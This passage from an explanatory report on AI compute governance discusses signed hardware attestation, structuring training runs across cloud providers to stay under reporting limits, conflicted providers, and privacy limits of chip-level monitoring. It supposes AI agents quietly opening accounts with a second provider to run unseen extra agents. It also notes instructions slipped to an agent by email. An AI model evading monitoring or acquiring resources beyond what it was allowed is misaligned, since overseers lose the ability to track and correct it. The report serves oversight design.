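4. The protected area signs the hash and the number together.
5. Ingrid verifies the signature with the manufacturer's help and compares the hash with the approved one.

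The random number prevents the agents from sending Ingrid last week's answer. If they have changed a single word of the instructions, the hash will be different. Neither Ingrid nor the cloud provider has to see the instructions.

The same signature can protect the readings in a test like Rahman and Tajdari's. They say that to work against a dishonest operator, their method would need signed readings, a way of reading the chip that the operator can't tamper with, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that secure hardware would give a regulator more confidence that a report came from the chips it is meant to describe.

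Attestation still leaves gaps. It identifies the software on one machine, but the agents may be doing the real work on another. An agent that starts with approved instructions can also pick up new ones later from an email. If Rowan uses a hosted model, the AI company has to provide the attestation, because Rowan doesn't run the model. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that someone with physical access to the chip can't extract the key. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

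### Work the provider doesn't see

Encryption hides the content of a customer's work but not how many hours it runs, how much power it uses or how much traffic it generates. A provider can therefore still bill for and classify an encrypted job, but it can't tell which data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test unless the customer agrees to attestation.

Splitting the work among several providers is a more serious problem. If a developer has to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, it could try to split a run equally among five providers so that none of them sees a run above the limit. Banks call the same practice structuring when a customer breaks up a large payment to avoid a report. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a regulator should assume apparently unrelated cloud customers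 may be working together.

Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last. If the limit is just above today's largest models, training the next generation under it would require more than ten providers, and few companies have that much hardware to rent. This argument has weakened as developers have learned to train models across distant sites with little communication between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models across continents with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. The review also discusses Mueller's skeptical view that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

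According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), detection is difficult unless providers share information with each other. But they are competitors, and sharing customer details could break competition law.

Rowan's agents could do something similar without a special training method, by opening an account with a second provider and running an extra agent there. The first provider would not notice, but the bank would have a record of the payments to the second provider unless somebody else was paying.

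A company that buys its own computers has no cloud provider to keep records, so outsiders have to rely on the seller's invoice and electricity records. A rack of AI servers that draws 10 kilowatts uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day, which would stand out on a small warehouse's bill but not on a steelworks'.

### Providers that are not independent

A provider's record is less trustworthy if the provider gains from a false report. In 2024, OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Both investors also supplied computing power to the companies they funded. Heim and colleagues saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships.

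Suppose a provider earns $50 million a year from an AI developer and owns a stake in it worth $2 billion. If an honest report to the regulator would cut the developer's value by a quarter, the provider would lose $500 million on its shares, ten times the yearly fees. A supplier with no stake would risk only the fees. A large provider may still report honestly to protect its reputation, but a regulator shouldn't rely on that.

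Some developers run their own data centers. Google, for example, builds them for its own AI products. Such a developer both keeps the usage records and writes the reports, which is the computing equivalent of self-custody. Hash chains and signatures help little if the developer controls the signing key and the only copy of the records.

Whether a record is independent also depends on whose report it is used to check. If Rowan's agents call a model that Anthropic hosts, Anthropic's record of the calls is outside Rowan's control and could be good evidence for Rowan's owners. But when Anthropic tests its own models, as it did before the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic is the reporter and controls the log of the test.

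Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers independent of their customers, protection for whistleblowers, and direct inspections of developers that own their hardware. A regulator-owned power meter would be especially useful there, because the developer's staff would only have to let the regulator install and guard it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

AI developers have good reasons to object to this record-keeping. A rival that knew how many chips a company rents, and when, could infer that a new model is coming, and some cloud providers are rivals. Foreign customers may also worry about governments gaining access to their data. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

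They answer that a scheme could cover only the few companies that use enormous amounts of computing power, and that providers could keep the details to themselves unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would spare ordinary customers. It would do less for a small AI-run business whose owners might want the same records, but the owners can arrange for them in their contract with the provider.

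Rahman and Tajdari's readings include no code, training data or model, and they add that this preserves privacy. However, Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical traces to recover a neural network's design and even its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A probe that takes ten million readings a second could therefore be used for spying as well as inspection.

A meter that takes readings less often reveals less, and Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second. The regulator could also have the classifier run on secure hardware at the data center that deletes the raw readings and sends the regulator only a signed answer on whether the chips were training a model.
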